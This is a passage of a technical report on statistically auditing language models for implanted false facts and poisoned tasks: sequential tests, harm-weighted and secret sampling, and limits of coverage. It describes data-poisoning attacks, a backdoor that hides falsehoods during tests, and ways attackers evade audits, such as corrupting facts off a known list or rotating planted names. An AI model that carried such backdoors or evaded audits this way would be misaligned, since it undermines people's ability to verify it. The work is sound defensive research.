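Adaptive questioning saves many more probes once the auditor has a suspicious answer and needs to know whether it is stable. The first few replies to rephrased versions of the question are often enough to decide, so the auditor can stop sooner than with a fixed number of rephrasings. The standard method for deciding when to stop is the sequential probability ratio test, which Wald (1945) introduced in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*.

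The test compares two explanations of the same replies. Suppose an unstable ordinary error recurs 30% of the time when the auditor rephrases the question, and an implanted answer recurs 70% of the time. Each recurrence is then 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 times as likely if the answer was implanted, and each correct reply is 2.33 times as likely if it was an ordinary error. The auditor multiplies these ratios together as the replies come in. If a is the acceptable chance of confirming an ordinary error and b the acceptable chance of dismissing an implanted one, the auditor

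- confirms the answer when the product reaches (1 − b)/a,
- dismisses it when the product falls to b/(1 − a), and
- asks again in between.

In this example, the test amounts to keeping a score. The auditor adds 1 when the false answer recurs and subtracts 1 when the model answers correctly, then confirms at +5 and dismisses at −4. This rule confirms 1.4% of unstable ordinary errors and dismisses 3.3% of implanted answers. It takes an average of 9.7 follow-up questions for an ordinary error and 11.8 for an implanted answer. A test with a fixed number of follow-ups would require 24 to keep both error rates as low. For the 1,300 or so ordinary errors in the running example, the scoring rule takes about 12,600 follow-up questions instead of 31,200.

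No test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test, as Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*. The proof assumes that the auditor has the two recurrence rates right, but the test still works if an implanted answer recurs more often than expected. If it recurs 90% of the time, the auditor needs about six questions to confirm it.

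Like any screen based on rephrasing, the test lets stable ordinary errors through, and an expert still has to examine those.

### Searching many facts for a rare one

An audit splits its probes between testing new facts and asking more questions about the same fact. *The Sample Complexity of Search over Multiple Populations* (Malloy, Tang and Nowak, 2012) works out how to balance the two when searching for a single rare item among many with noisy observations. Its examples include finding a vacant radio channel and listening for signals from other civilizations.

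Their answer depends on how much an observation reveals. Let P0 be the distribution of replies about an uncorrupted fact and P1 the distribution for a corrupted one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence

D = Σ P0(y) ln(P0(y)/P1(y))

is the average evidence, on a logarithmic scale, that one reply about an uncorrupted fact gives against corruption. When corrupted facts are rare, any reliable search needs on average at least about 1/p observations or 1/(p·D), whichever is larger, where p is the prevalence.

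If uncorrupted facts produce a wrong answer 5% of the time and corrupted ones 80%, D is 1.34. The minimum is 1/p, or 10,000 questions, the average number needed to reach a corrupted fact. If corrupted facts produce a wrong answer only 20% of the time, as in some multi-step tasks, D falls to 0.094 and the minimum rises to about 106,000.

Malloy and colleagues showed that a series of Wald's tests, one per item, comes within a constant factor of this minimum. For biased coins, the searcher adds 1 to a coin's score for heads and subtracts 1 for tails, moves to a new coin as soon as the score drops below zero, and stops when the score reaches an upper limit. Most coins therefore get only a few flips. Suppose one coin in 10,000 lands heads 70% of the time and the rest land heads 30% of the time. By their formula, the search takes up to about 44,000 flips on average. Only about 40 of those flips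 are used to confirm the find with an error rate of about 1%.

A plan that gives every item the same number of observations does worse, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of 1/p. Suppose that repeated questions in an audit give independent answers, with the same 5% and 80% rates. An auditor who asks eight versions of every question and reports a fact if at least six answers are wrong needs about 260,000 questions for 95% detection. An auditor who asks one version, and the other seven only after a wrong answer, needs about 51,000. Under either plan, the auditor wrongly accuses a clean model about 1% of the time. Auditors would screen for wrong answers and then confirm them anyway, and doing so already provides most of the reduction in questions.

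Wald's test requires knowing how often a corrupted fact produces a wrong answer, which an auditor doesn't know in advance. Malloy and colleagues describe a simpler procedure, sequential thresholding, that often doesn't need this number. It takes one observation of an item, then two new ones if the first looks unusual, then three if those do too, and drops the item the first time a batch looks ordinary. The search for extraterrestrial signals works in a similar way, testing each frequency up to five times. Malloy and colleagues also found that underestimating the prevalence of corrupted items adds few observations, whereas overestimating it makes false detections more likely.

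*On the Detection of Mixture Distributions* (Jamieson, Haas and Recht, 2016) studies searches in which neither the prevalence nor the two rates are known. If the two kinds of item behave much alike, a plan that makes a small, fixed number of observations per item can need a total that grows with 1/p² instead of 1/p. An adaptive search avoids most of this increase. When the prevalence is unknown, for example, it starts by assuming a high prevalence, searches as many items as that would require, and halves the assumed prevalence each time it finds nothing. If the rare items are easy to recognize, not knowing the rates adds little to the total, because the main difficulty is reaching a rare item.

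In the same work, Jamieson and colleagues prove that a procedure that reliably finds a rare item at any prevalence will almost never stop when there are none, as in a clean model. Even with adaptive methods, an auditor therefore has to choose the smallest number of corrupted facts worth detecting, which is ten in the running example.

### Why correct answers don't point to the next probe

All these methods adapt the number of questions asked about each fact, but not the order in which facts are tested. Unless there is some pattern in which facts are corrupted, no rule for picking the next fact can do better than random order.

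Suppose that every set of ten facts is equally likely to be the corrupted set, and that probes are perfect. Until the first hit, the auditor sees only correct answers, so an auditor following any given rule will always try facts in the same order up to that point. Every order has the same chance of reaching a corrupted fact within n probes, because every set of ten is equally likely. Each correct answer makes every remaining fact slightly more likely to be corrupted, but by the same amount, so it doesn't favor any particular next probe.

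Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) prove a more general version in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*. They consider AI agents that score equally well but differ in one hidden behavior, and an auditor who has to work out which of M candidate behaviors an agent has. If each query can expose at most k candidates, the auditor's chance of naming the right one after n queries is at most

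(nk + 1)/M.

Testing 100,000 candidates one at a time takes at least 94,999 queries for 95% success. This is one fewer than the number of random probes needed to find a single corrupted fact, because the auditor may guess at the end. By the same formula, the minimum would fall to about 1,900 if each query tested 50 candidates at once. Binary splitting is efficient because each pooled test covers a large part of the list.

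Shihab and colleagues also give a limit for noisy answers. In this setting, at most one of M candidates is anomalous, and its samples differ from ordinary ones only in their probability distribution, by an amount D. To detect whether there is an anomaly, with false-alarm and miss probabilities adding up to at most 1/3, any test needs on the order of M/D samples, even if it chooses each sample based on all the earlier ones.

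The proof uses the fact that a sample provides evidence only about the candidate it comes from. If nothing is anomalous, n samples provide on average at most nD/M units of evidence about a randomly chosen candidate, however the auditor divides them. A standard inequality then shows that the two error probabilities add up to at least 1 − √(nD/2M), so n must be at least 8M/(9D) for their sum to be 1/3 or less.

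With 100,000 candidates and D = 1.34, the minimum is about 66,000 samples. With D = 0.094, it is about 950,000. If ten candidates are anomalous instead of one, these minimums fall to a tenth. An actual scan usually needs more samples than the minimum, often by a factor that grows with the logarithm of M. Asking the questions in a better order can't get around the limit. To lower the number of samples required, an auditor needs questions that reveal more, fewer candidates, or answers that carry information about other candidates.

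### When the corrupted facts are close together

An attacker may well plant related falsehoods, for instance about one drug or company. Suppose again that the 100,000 facts cover 1,000 topics, with 100 facts each, and that all ten corrupted facts belong to the same topic.

Even if the auditor spreads the probes evenly over the topics, it still takes 25,000 probes, or 25 per topic, to have a 95.2% chance of finding a first corrupted fact. An ordinary random draw would need fewer than 900 more for the same chance.

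After the first hit, the auditor needs at most 99 more probes to find the other nine corrupted facts, because they are all among the remaining 99 facts in that topic. If the ten facts were scattered at random, the auditor would have to probe about 90,900 facts on average to find the last one. Clustering therefore greatly reduces the number of probes needed to identify all the corrupted facts, but hardly changes the number needed to detect corruption.

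Searching the rest of a topic after a hit is worth trying even if the auditor only suspects clustering, because a wrong suspicion wastes at most 99 probes. But the auditor first has to confirm that the hit is corruption and not an ordinary error. At a 5% ordinary error rate, 25,000 probes produce about 1,250 ordinary errors, spread over most of the topics, so an auditor who searched the whole topic after each one would check nearly the entire list.

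Choosing probes from earlier answers helps the auditor find the first false fact sooner only if those answers indicate how close the probes were to it. The model's plain answers don't indicate this when the false fact is perfectly isolated, because answers about nearby facts look normal. If the false fact also causes errors in related answers, the auditor can use those errors to narrow the search.

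An experiment on a different problem shows how much a visible signal can reduce the number of queries. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model had seen a text in training by checking whether related context changed its prediction of particular words. The context changed the prediction at only about 10% of positions. In theory, an auditor who knew those positions would need about 9.5 times fewer queries than one who picked positions at random, and in one measurement the auditor needed at least 8.8 times fewer. But the only sure way to know the positions is to query them all. A practical shortcut that favored word sequences also found in similar documents needed about three times fewer queries.

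In the running example, a signal that showed which third of the list contained the ten corrupted facts would cut the probes needed from 25,886 to about 8,600. If the signal is available before any questioning, the auditor can use it to shorten the list. Choosing probes based on earlier answers is useful when the signal appears only in the model's replies.

### Searching near earlier errors

Earlier answers can guide the search for ordinary errors, because a model that gets one fact wrong often gets similar facts wrong too. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025) used this pattern in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*. Their method, stochastic error ascent, searched 28.8 million paragraphs from 7.1 million Wikipedia pages for subjects that a model knew poorly.

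The search starts with 40 paragraphs from 13 broad categories. For each paragraph, GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions and rephrases them, giving 25 in total. If the tested model misses more than half, the paragraph becomes a source for the next round. The program then finds pages whose summaries resemble the sources, retrieves the most similar paragraphs within them, and picks 40 at random. It also drops any source whose later descendants are easy for the model. After 20 rounds, the model has answered 20,000 questions on about 800 paragraphs, or 0.003% of the collection.

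The researchers tested eight models and compared the search with two other automated methods:

- **AutoBencher** retrieves pages on a chosen topic and builds difficult tests from them. With 2,000 questions for each method, models got 38% of the questions from stochastic error ascent wrong, compared with 30% of AutoBencher's, a relative gain of 26.7%. The cost per error was nine times lower.
- **Automated Capability Discovery** has a language model invent tasks without consulting outside material. On the same budget, of 20,000 calls to the tested model plus the cost of writing questions, stochastic error ascent found 40.7 times as many errors at 599 times lower cost per error.

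The comparison between stochastic error ascent and AutoBencher is more informative than the one with Automated Capability Discovery. The latter comparison counts poorly known paragraphs for stochastic error ascent but failed tasks for Automated Capability Discovery, so the two counts measure different things.

The best evidence that earlier answers helped is a comparison with a version of the search that picked paragraphs at random. In four models, the random version's overall error rate barely rose over the rounds, while the full method's rose steeply and then leveled off. Five students checked 1,000 of the generated questions and found that the source paragraph supported the answer every time. Writing the questions cost about $28 to $33 per model, and answering them cost between $0.35 and $48.

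However, the method is poorly suited to finding implanted facts, because it directs probes toward subjects where the model makes many ordinary errors, and an implanted fact may be in a subject the model otherwise knows well. A single false date might affect only two of the 25 questions about a paragraph, far short of the half needed to trigger further probes. The method also raises the share of questions that produce ordinary errors to 38%, and the auditor has to screen all of those errors.

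The search also depends on where it starts. Song and colleagues mapped the errors and found that models had weaknesses in different areas. Those of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini were concentrated in culture and the arts. The researchers tried to extend the search by training a small model to predict errors, but its accuracy stayed below 70%.

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach in *FACT-AUDIT*, which tests how well models check claims. Several AI agents write test cases, grade the tested model's verdicts and explanations, and then write new cases that resemble those it handled badly. This method also finds general weaknesses. Because the scores come from deliberately difficult cases, an auditor can't read them as the model's overall error rate.

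Choosing probes similar to earlier errors would be more useful against false facts that spread. If a planted claim corrupts dozens of related answers, the auditor can find one and search nearby. But the corrupted answers have to be dense enough to stand out from ordinary errors, and a careful attacker would try to prevent that.

### Ranking tasks before searching them

An auditor can also compare a model with the version it was built from. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) uses this comparison to look for poisoned tasks instead of false facts. In these attacks, someone adds a few examples to the fine-tuning data so that the model inserts chosen content when it performs one kind of task. For example, a model might mention Guatemala in most of the short verses it writes. The attacks use no trigger phrase, and the auditor knows neither the task nor the content.

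The audit has two stages. In the first, the auditor runs up to 30 prompts for each of 141 candidate tasks. The base model writes a continuation of up to 64 tokens for each prompt. Both models then read the same text, and the auditor compares the probabilities they assign to the next token at every position. Each task's score is the average difference, and the three highest-scoring tasks go on to the second stage.

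In the second stage, the auditor collects 90 full responses per task from each model. A task counts as poisoned if some word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses and in none of the base model's. Further filters remove words that repeat the prompt.

The main test used 108 poisoned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each was trained on 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The first stage ranked the target task among the top three in 73 models, and the complete audit identified the right task in 56. Many of the failures involved weak attacks. In the 53 models where the planted content appeared in at least 60% of responses on the target task, the audit identified the right task in 45. It identified a wrong task in only one of the 108 models, and it flagged one of 30 clean models. On 108 poisoned models from the Qwen family,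 it identified the right task in 61.

The number of tasks passed to the second stage makes a large difference, as the results for the Llama models show.

| Tasks searched in detail | Target tasks found, of 108 poisoned models | Clean models flagged, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 |
| 3 | 56 | 0 |
| 5 | 61 | 2 |
| 10 | 64 | 3 |

The top-ranked task alone is a poor guide because ordinary fine-tuning also changes a model. In the Llama models, the target ranked first only 12 times, and one of two other tasks ranked first in all the remaining cases.

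Ranking the tasks first reduced both computing time and false alarms. When Sun and colleagues skipped the ranking and searched all 141 tasks in detail, the search took about 31 times as much computing time. It flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and named the right task in only 16 of the 108 poisoned ones, compared with 55 for the two-stage method on the same responses. Testing more tasks gave harmless phrases more chances to cross the threshold. If tasks were independent, a false-alarm rate of about 0.9% per task would flag 70% of clean models when the auditor tests all 141 tasks, but only 2.5% when the auditor tests three.

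The method's success depends on how much else has changed in the model. When the researchers trained 12 of the models on 40 or 100 clean tasks instead of 20, the target dropped out of the top three in most of them, and the audit named the right task in at most two of the 12, down from eight. Searching ten tasks instead of three brought the number back to eight, but the second stage took 3.3 times as much work. Rewording the prompts weakened both the attacks and the audit, which named the right task in 34 of the 108 models. An earlier attack that rotated among five names for the same thing escaped detection because no single name appeared often enough.

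These results show that a graded signal can direct an audit before the audit finds anything false. But finding one poisoned task among 141 is much easier than finding ten false facts among 100,000. The planted content also recurred across responses to different prompts, whereas a false drug dose might appear in the answer to only one question. The first stage also has to examine every candidate, which in the running example would mean comparing the two models on all 100,000 facts, though each comparison might take little compute.

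The ranking can't lead an auditor to a task that isn't on the candidate list. When Sun and colleagues removed the target task from the 141 candidates, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. For the other eight, it identified the wrong task but still found some of the planted content, or something from the same category, because those attacks had spread beyond their target.

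## How should probes be divided when some facts matter more than others?

An auditor who knows which false facts would do the most harm should probe those facts at a higher rate. If there are few of them, this barely lowers the chance of detecting corruption among the rest. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 facts in the running example are drug doses, and a false dose would do ten times as much harm as any other false fact. With 25,886 uniform random probes, the auditor has a 26% chance of catching a single false dose. If the auditor instead checks all 1,000 doses and draws the other 24,886 probes from the remaining facts, the auditor will catch any false dose, assuming perfect probes. The chance of detecting ten corrupted facts among the other 99,000 falls from 95% to 94.5%.

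### Stratified and monetary-unit sampling

This is stratified sampling with a higher rate for some groups. The Financial Audit Manual from GAO (2026), the US government's audit office, describes a similar plan, in which an auditor examines every inventory item worth more than $10 million and samples the rest. The two results together support a conclusion about the whole inventory. But GAO warns that results from hand-picked items apply only to those items, so a thousand correct answers about doses are no evidence that the model is right about treaties.

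When stakes vary from item to item, financial auditors often use monetary-unit sampling, which treats each dollar as a separate item. As *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* explains, the auditor adds up the recorded amounts along the list, picks dollars at fixed intervals in the running total, and examines the items that contain them. A $1,000 invoice is ten times as likely to be selected as a $100 one. The method always selects items larger than the interval and never selects items recorded at zero, so the auditor examines both kinds separately. Kenneth Stringer, of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, presented an early version in 1963. He wanted a method that still worked when a sample contained no errors, because the usual formulas put the margin of error at zero in that case.

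For a model, a harm weight replaces the dollar amount. One reasonable weight is the harm from one wrong answer multiplied by the number of people who ask. In the running example, each dose has a weight of 10 and every other fact has a weight of 1, for a total weight of 109,000.

Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes*, developed a related method for recounts. Applied to facts, it probes fact *i* with probability

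1 − β^(w_i/M),

where w_i is the fact's harm weight, M is the smallest total harm worth detecting, and β is the acceptable chance of missing it. If the auditor decides on each fact independently, the chance of missing several corrupted facts is β raised to their combined weight divided by M. The chance of detection therefore depends only on the total harm, however the attacker spreads it.

With M = 10 and β = 0.05, the auditor probes 95% of the doses and 25.9% of the other facts, or about 26,600 facts in all. This gives a 95% chance of detecting corruption if one dose is false, and the same chance if ten other facts are false. It takes only about 700 more probes than the uniform plan, which would probably miss a single false dose.

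Ignoring differences in precinct size can make an audit less likely to catch fraud. Aslam and colleagues used data from an Ohio congressional race with 640 precincts of 132 to 1,637 voters each. They again assumed a 1% margin of victory and a 20% limit on the votes changed in any precinct. If the precincts were all the same size, recounting 93 random ones would give a 92% chance of catching enough fraud to change the result. With the real sizes, the chance was only 67%, because the seven largest precincts could hold all the fraud. Weighted selection restored the 92% chance with about the same number of precincts, although officials would have to count 11% more votes.

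*Conservative statistical post-election audits* (2008) points out that weighted selection might raise legal objections in elections, because some ballots would be more likely to be recounted than others. That objection doesn't apply to choosing which facts to probe in a model.

### When the attacker knows the rule

An attacker may know how the auditor weights the facts and choose a target accordingly. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes the general form of this problem, called an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources checks on someone who has a reason to break the rules. Applications of inspection games include arms control, tax auditing and fare evasion.

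Suppose the attacker corrupts one fact and knows the chance that the auditor will probe each one, but not which facts the auditor will actually draw. Fact *i* has harm w_i, and the auditor probes it with probability x_i. These probabilities add up to the probe budget n. If a perfect probe prevents all the harm, corrupting fact *i* does an expected harm of

w_i(1 − x_i).

The attacker picks the fact for which this is largest, so the auditor wants to make the largest value as small as possible. Call that value v. To keep every fact at or below v, the auditor needs w_i(1 − x_i) ≤ v, which means x_i ≥ 1 − v/w_i. A fact with w_i ≤ v needs no probes at all. The cheapest rule is therefore

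x_i = max(0, 1 − v/w_i),

and the budget determines v, because the x_i must add up to n. A lower v would require more probes than the auditor has. Every fact that the auditor might probe now offers the attacker the same expected harm, v, and the rest offer no more.

If 1,000 doses each have harm 10 and 99,000 other facts each have harm 1, the first 900 probes all go to doses. Each dose then has a 90% chance of being probed, so its expected harm is 10 × 0.1 = 1, the same as for each of the other facts, which are unprobed. Spreading the same 900 probes uniformly over all 100,000 facts would leave a worst expected harm of 9.9.

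Beyond 900 probes, the auditor has to reduce the expected harm from both groups together. The budget equation becomes

1,000(1 − v/10) + 99,000(1 − v) = n, so v = (100,000 − n)/99,100.

Each further probe lowers the worst expected harm by only about a thousandth as much as each of the first 900 did.

| Probe budget | Doses probed | Other facts probed | Worst expected harm | Worst expected harm, uniform sampling |
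|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 5.0 | 9.95 |
| 900 | 900 | 0 | 1.0 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 9,091 | 0.91 | 9.0 |
| 25,886 | 925 | 24,961 | 0.75 | 7.4 |
| 50,450 | 950 | 49,500 | 0.50 | 5.0 |

Probing strictly in proportion to harm does much worse on a small budget. Only about 83 of 900 probes then go to doses, which leaves a worst expected harm of 9.2. Monetary-unit sampling suits an auditor worried about a large total error spread over many items, but this attacker needs to corrupt only one fact.

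Imperfect probes change the order in which the auditor should test facts. At a sensitivity of 0.8, asking one question about every dose still leaves an expected harm of 2 for each. The auditor should then ask about 625 of the doses again before testing any other facts. If the two answers about a dose are independent, this brings the worst expected harm down to 1 after a total of 1,625 probes. If all facts mattered equally, the auditor would test every fact once before repeating any.

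Real audits also have specialists who can't replace one another. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) models this by letting each inspection resource cover only certain targets. If only a pharmacist can judge the answers about doses and has time to check 500 of them, the worst expected harm stays at 5, no matter how many other facts the auditor's colleagues check.

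Their model extends *Audit Games* (2013), in which an auditor, such as a hospital monitoring access to health records, decides which accesses to review and how severely to punish violations. The auditor does better by committing to a random rule in advance than it would if both sides responded to each other. In the simpler game here, the attacker's gain equals the auditor's loss, so announcing the rule neither helps nor hurts the auditor.

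Such games can be much harder to solve when attackers have different aims. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) notes that computing the best commitment is hard even against two opponents. An auditor who only wants to limit harm can avoid this difficulty, because v is an upper limit on the harm no matter which fact an attacker picks or why.

### Why the draw has to be secret

A fixed, published question list gives no assurance about the facts it leaves out. Suppose the list contains 900 of the 1,000 doses. An attacker who has read it can corrupt one of the other 100 and do the full harm of 10. If the auditor instead draws 900 doses at random and keeps the draw secret, the worst expected harm is 1. Publishing the questions is safe only if the list covers every fact in a group, such as all 1,000 doses.

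The SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) reports that the accounting firm KPMG altered past audit work after receiving stolen information about its regulator's upcoming inspections. According to the SEC order, staff obtained the confidential list of 2016 inspections and revised the paperwork for some of the audits on it. KPMG's inspection results improved substantially. Because the selection had leaked, the inspectors could no longer infer much from their sample about the audits they hadn't selected.

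The auditor can publish the rule, and also the draw once nobody can change the model's weights. In the election audits that Aslam and colleagues describe, officials print each precinct's probability, roll ten-sided dice to make the selection, and publish a video of the rolls so the public can check that nobody steered the choice. A model auditor could do the same, but would need a new draw for the next version, since an attacker could have read the old one.

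### Sampling the way people use the model

An auditor can sample real conversations instead of assigning weights by hand. Facts that users ask about often are then more likely to be sampled, as in monetary-unit sampling but with messages in place of dollars.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this approach at OpenAI. They took conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply, had the new model write a replacement, and graded the result for 20 kinds of misbehavior. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations across several releases. When the rate of a type of misbehavior rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. They also compared the simulation with test prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. On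 the types of banned content that both methods covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the test prompts 54%. The simulation's frequency estimates were sometimes far off, and one was 21 times too low.

Conversations drawn this way also look less like tests. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of conversations from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real or simulated conversations. This matters little for detecting a corrupted fact, which should appear in both settings, but it could help expose a backdoor that hides a falsehood during tests.

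But sampling by use is a poor way to find rare, severe failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its experiments at failures that occur in about one in 200,000 messages. If a false dose came up once in 10 million messages, a sample of a million would have about a 10% chance of including it, and a 95% chance would require a sample of about 30 million. Asking about all 1,000 doses directly takes 1,000 probes. Williams and colleagues suggest a stratified version that includes more conversations likely to go wrong and then corrects the estimates for the oversampling. For false facts, the auditor could oversample conversations about medicine.

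Outside auditors rarely have access to private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Predictions from this data were typically within a factor of three of the real rates, but were much worse for misbehavior linked to agentic work. By the 3/p approximation, a sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one instance of a problem that affects 0.003% of conversations.

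Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, give a mathematical reason to test a model on the task it will perform. They study models that predict the results of expensive experiments, such as a material's performance, and then select the most promising candidate. If a fraction p of predictions are much too high, the chance that the model selects one of them from N candidates can be as high as about Np. An error that affects one candidate in 10,000 can thus spoil up to about a tenth of selections from 1,000 candidates, yet it would look negligible in a random check of the predictions. Ma and Zhao therefore recommend checking the candidates that the model selects.

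The same could happen if someone asks a language model which of 1,000 drugs has the highest safe dose, and one dose is falsely high. If every false dose wins its comparison, checking the winners from 30 such comparisons would give about a 95% chance of finding a corruption that affects one drug in 10,000. The auditor would verify only 30 answers, although the model would still have to compare 30,000 doses. In practice, at a 5% error rate, each comparison would also include about 50 ordinary errors, and one that is much too high could easily win instead. Checking winners would also miss doses that are falsely low.

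### What happens if the harm weights are wrong

Blocki and colleagues observe that the inputs to such a game are never known with certainty. Only the ratios between the weights affect the division of probes, so the auditor doesn't need to measure harm in absolute terms. If no fact's true harm is more than *c* times its weight, the worst expected harm is at most *c* times the calculated v.

Underestimating the harm a fact could do can leave it with too few probes. If the auditor gives doses a weight of 5 when the true figure is 10, about 800 of the 900 probes still go to doses, but the worst expected harm doubles to 2. Overlooking a dangerous fact entirely is worse. If one of the 99,000 supposedly minor facts, perhaps an antidote for a common poison, could also do a harm of 10, an auditor with 900 probes would never check it, and the attacker could do the full harm. With 25,886 probes, the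 expected harm from corrupting that fact is 7.5, almost the same as the 7.4 under uniform sampling.

Overestimating the harm from a small group has little downside. If the auditor gives doses a weight of 20 instead of 10, the first 900 probes still all go to doses, and the worst expected harm is still 1, so it is sensible to give a small group a high weight when in doubt. Giving a large group a high weight would use up the budget, because 20,000 facts with a weight of 10 would need 18,000 probes to bring their expected harm down to 1.

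An auditor with a small budget should also set aside about 300 probes for a uniform draw from the whole list. These probes would almost certainly miss a single corrupted fact that the auditor had overlooked, but would have a 95% chance of detecting an attack that corrupted 1,000 facts the auditor considered unimportant.

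## What happens when the auditor cannot list the facts that matter?

If some corrupted facts are missing from the fact list, the chance of detection has a ceiling that no number of probes can raise. Suppose each of the ten corrupted facts in the running example has an independent 10% chance of being on the list. An auditor who checks every listed fact with perfect probes has a 65% chance of finding any corruption.

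### The ceiling on detection

If the coverage is c, each corrupted fact is missing from the list with probability 1 − c. If the omissions are independent, all d corrupted facts are missing with probability (1 − c)^d, and no probe can then find one. The chance of detection therefore can't exceed

1 − (1 − c)^d.

At a coverage of 10%, the ceiling is 27% for three corrupted facts and 65% for ten.

Below the ceiling, low coverage has the same effect as low sensitivity. The auditor detects a corrupted fact only if it is on the list, the auditor draws it and the probe reveals it. If s is the sensitivity, the auditor misses all d corrupted facts with probability about (1 − c·s·n/N)^d, so 95% detection of ten corrupted facts takes about 25,887/(c·s) probes. The table assumes perfect probes and a list of 100,000 facts.

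| Coverage | Ceiling, 1 corrupted fact | Ceiling, 3 corrupted facts | Ceiling, 10 corrupted facts | Probes for 95%, 10 corrupted facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 10% | Impossible |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 65% | Impossible |
| 26% | 26% | 59% | 95% | 99,600 |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 99.9% | 51,800 |
| 80% | 80% | 99% | Almost 100% | 32,400 |

At a coverage of 10%, the usual 25,886 probes give a 23% chance of detection, and checking the other 74,000 or so facts raises it to 65%. An auditor can often make up for low sensitivity by repeating questions, but this can't detect corruption in facts that aren't on the list.

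Omissions are rarely independent, because a list usually covers some subjects well and others hardly at all. Suppose a list contains 19% of the facts in half of all subjects and 1% in the other half, which averages 10%. If all ten corrupted facts belong to one randomly chosen subject, the ceiling on the chance of detection is 88% in a well-covered subject and 10% in a poorly covered one, or 49% on average. If the list instead covers a tenth of subjects completely and omits the rest, the ceiling falls to 10%, the same as for a single corrupted fact. An attacker who has seen the list can choose to corrupt only facts that aren't on it, which reduces its coverage of the corrupted facts to zero.

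### How many facts there are

Nobody has counted the facts in a large language model, but the GPTKB project in Dresden has made models write out tens of millions. The researchers start with one subject and prompt the model for all the facts it can produce about that subject, as short statements that link the subject to another thing or a value. Every new person, place or thing in the replies becomes the subject of another request.

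*Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) describes the first large run, which drew 101 million statements about 2.9 million subjects from GPT-4o-mini in 27 hours for $3,500. The run stopped at a preset depth, so the model could have continued. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) reports another 100 million statements from GPT-4.1. For *GPTKB 2.0*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) merged different names for the same thing during the run and ended up with 38.4 million statements about 1.6 million subjects.

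A list of 100,000 facts covers only 0.26% of the 38.4 million in the GPTKB 2.0 collection. If an attacker corrupted ten of those facts at random and the auditor also chose the list at random, the chance of detection would be at most 2.6%. Reaching 95% would take a list of about 10 million facts and a perfect probe of each. Real attackers don't pick at random, so an auditor can do better by listing the facts that someone would have a reason to corrupt. Coverage then depends on how well the auditor guesses the attacker's aims.

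Public databases, an obvious source for such a list, have gaps. Hu and colleagues found that 36.8% of the subjects in GPTKB 2.0 were missing from Wikidata, a free database linked to Wikipedia. Human checkers could verify 96% of a sample of subjects, so most of the missing ones must be real. An auditor who took every fact from Wikidata would have no questions about the missing subjects.

The auditor could instead have the audited model write the list, which may include a planted claim that nobody would have thought to ask about. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) presents a tool that does this for any topic, but cautions that the output is only a lower bound on the model's knowledge. The number of statements depends on the prompt. For example, one model produced 63,900 statements about San Francisco in Spanish and 51,200 in English.

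Obscure facts are also the least likely to appear. Giordano and Razniewski repeated runs with identical settings and found that any two runs on ancient Babylon shared only a third of their combined names. The overlap was even lower for subjects missing from Wikidata. Some of the difference was only in wording, such as "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk," but even with a looser measure that allows for this, only about half of the obscure names had a match in another run. Merging several runs would therefore lengthen the list, mostly with obscure facts.

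With a list written by the model, the auditor again has to separate planted claims from ordinary errors. Human checkers judged 2% of a sample of GPTKB 2.0 statements false, which would mean about 770,000 false statements in the whole collection. If ten planted claims were among them, the auditor would have to screen out all the rest. Some models also never finish their lists. On the Babylon topic, GPT-4.1-mini finished with about 11,700 statements, while Llama 4 Scout had produced 2.5 million after four days, most of them invented.

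### Why questions outnumber facts

An auditor can ask about each fact in many ways. GPTKB 2.0 contains 128 names for the United States. The auditor can also ask in different languages, request a single word or an essay, and put the question at the start or the end of a long conversation. With five wordings, ten languages and four kinds of context, 100,000 facts become 20 million prompts.

Facts also combine. The lengths of 1,000 rivers give 499,500 comparisons between two rivers, and an attacker might corrupt just one of them.

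If a model repeats a false claim however the auditor asks, one version of the question is enough to detect it. But if the model makes the claim in response to only one of the 200 versions, an auditor who picks a version at random has a 0.5% chance of seeing it, even if the fact is on the list. Such narrow conditions lower effective coverage just as missing facts do.

### Estimating what has not come up yet

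An auditor who samples a model's statements can estimate how much the sample has missed. Suppose the auditor asks a model 5,000 times for a fact about medicines, merges answers that mean the same thing, and finds 1,200 facts that came up exactly once. Good–Turing estimation puts the chance that the next answer will be new at

1,200/5,000 = 24%.

We can see why by comparing each of the 5,000 answers with the other 4,999. An answer's fact is missing from the others exactly when it came up only once in the whole sample, which is true of 1,200 answers. According to *STADS* (2018), Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War.

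The estimate is fairly rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that, for n independent draws, the error is at most

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n)

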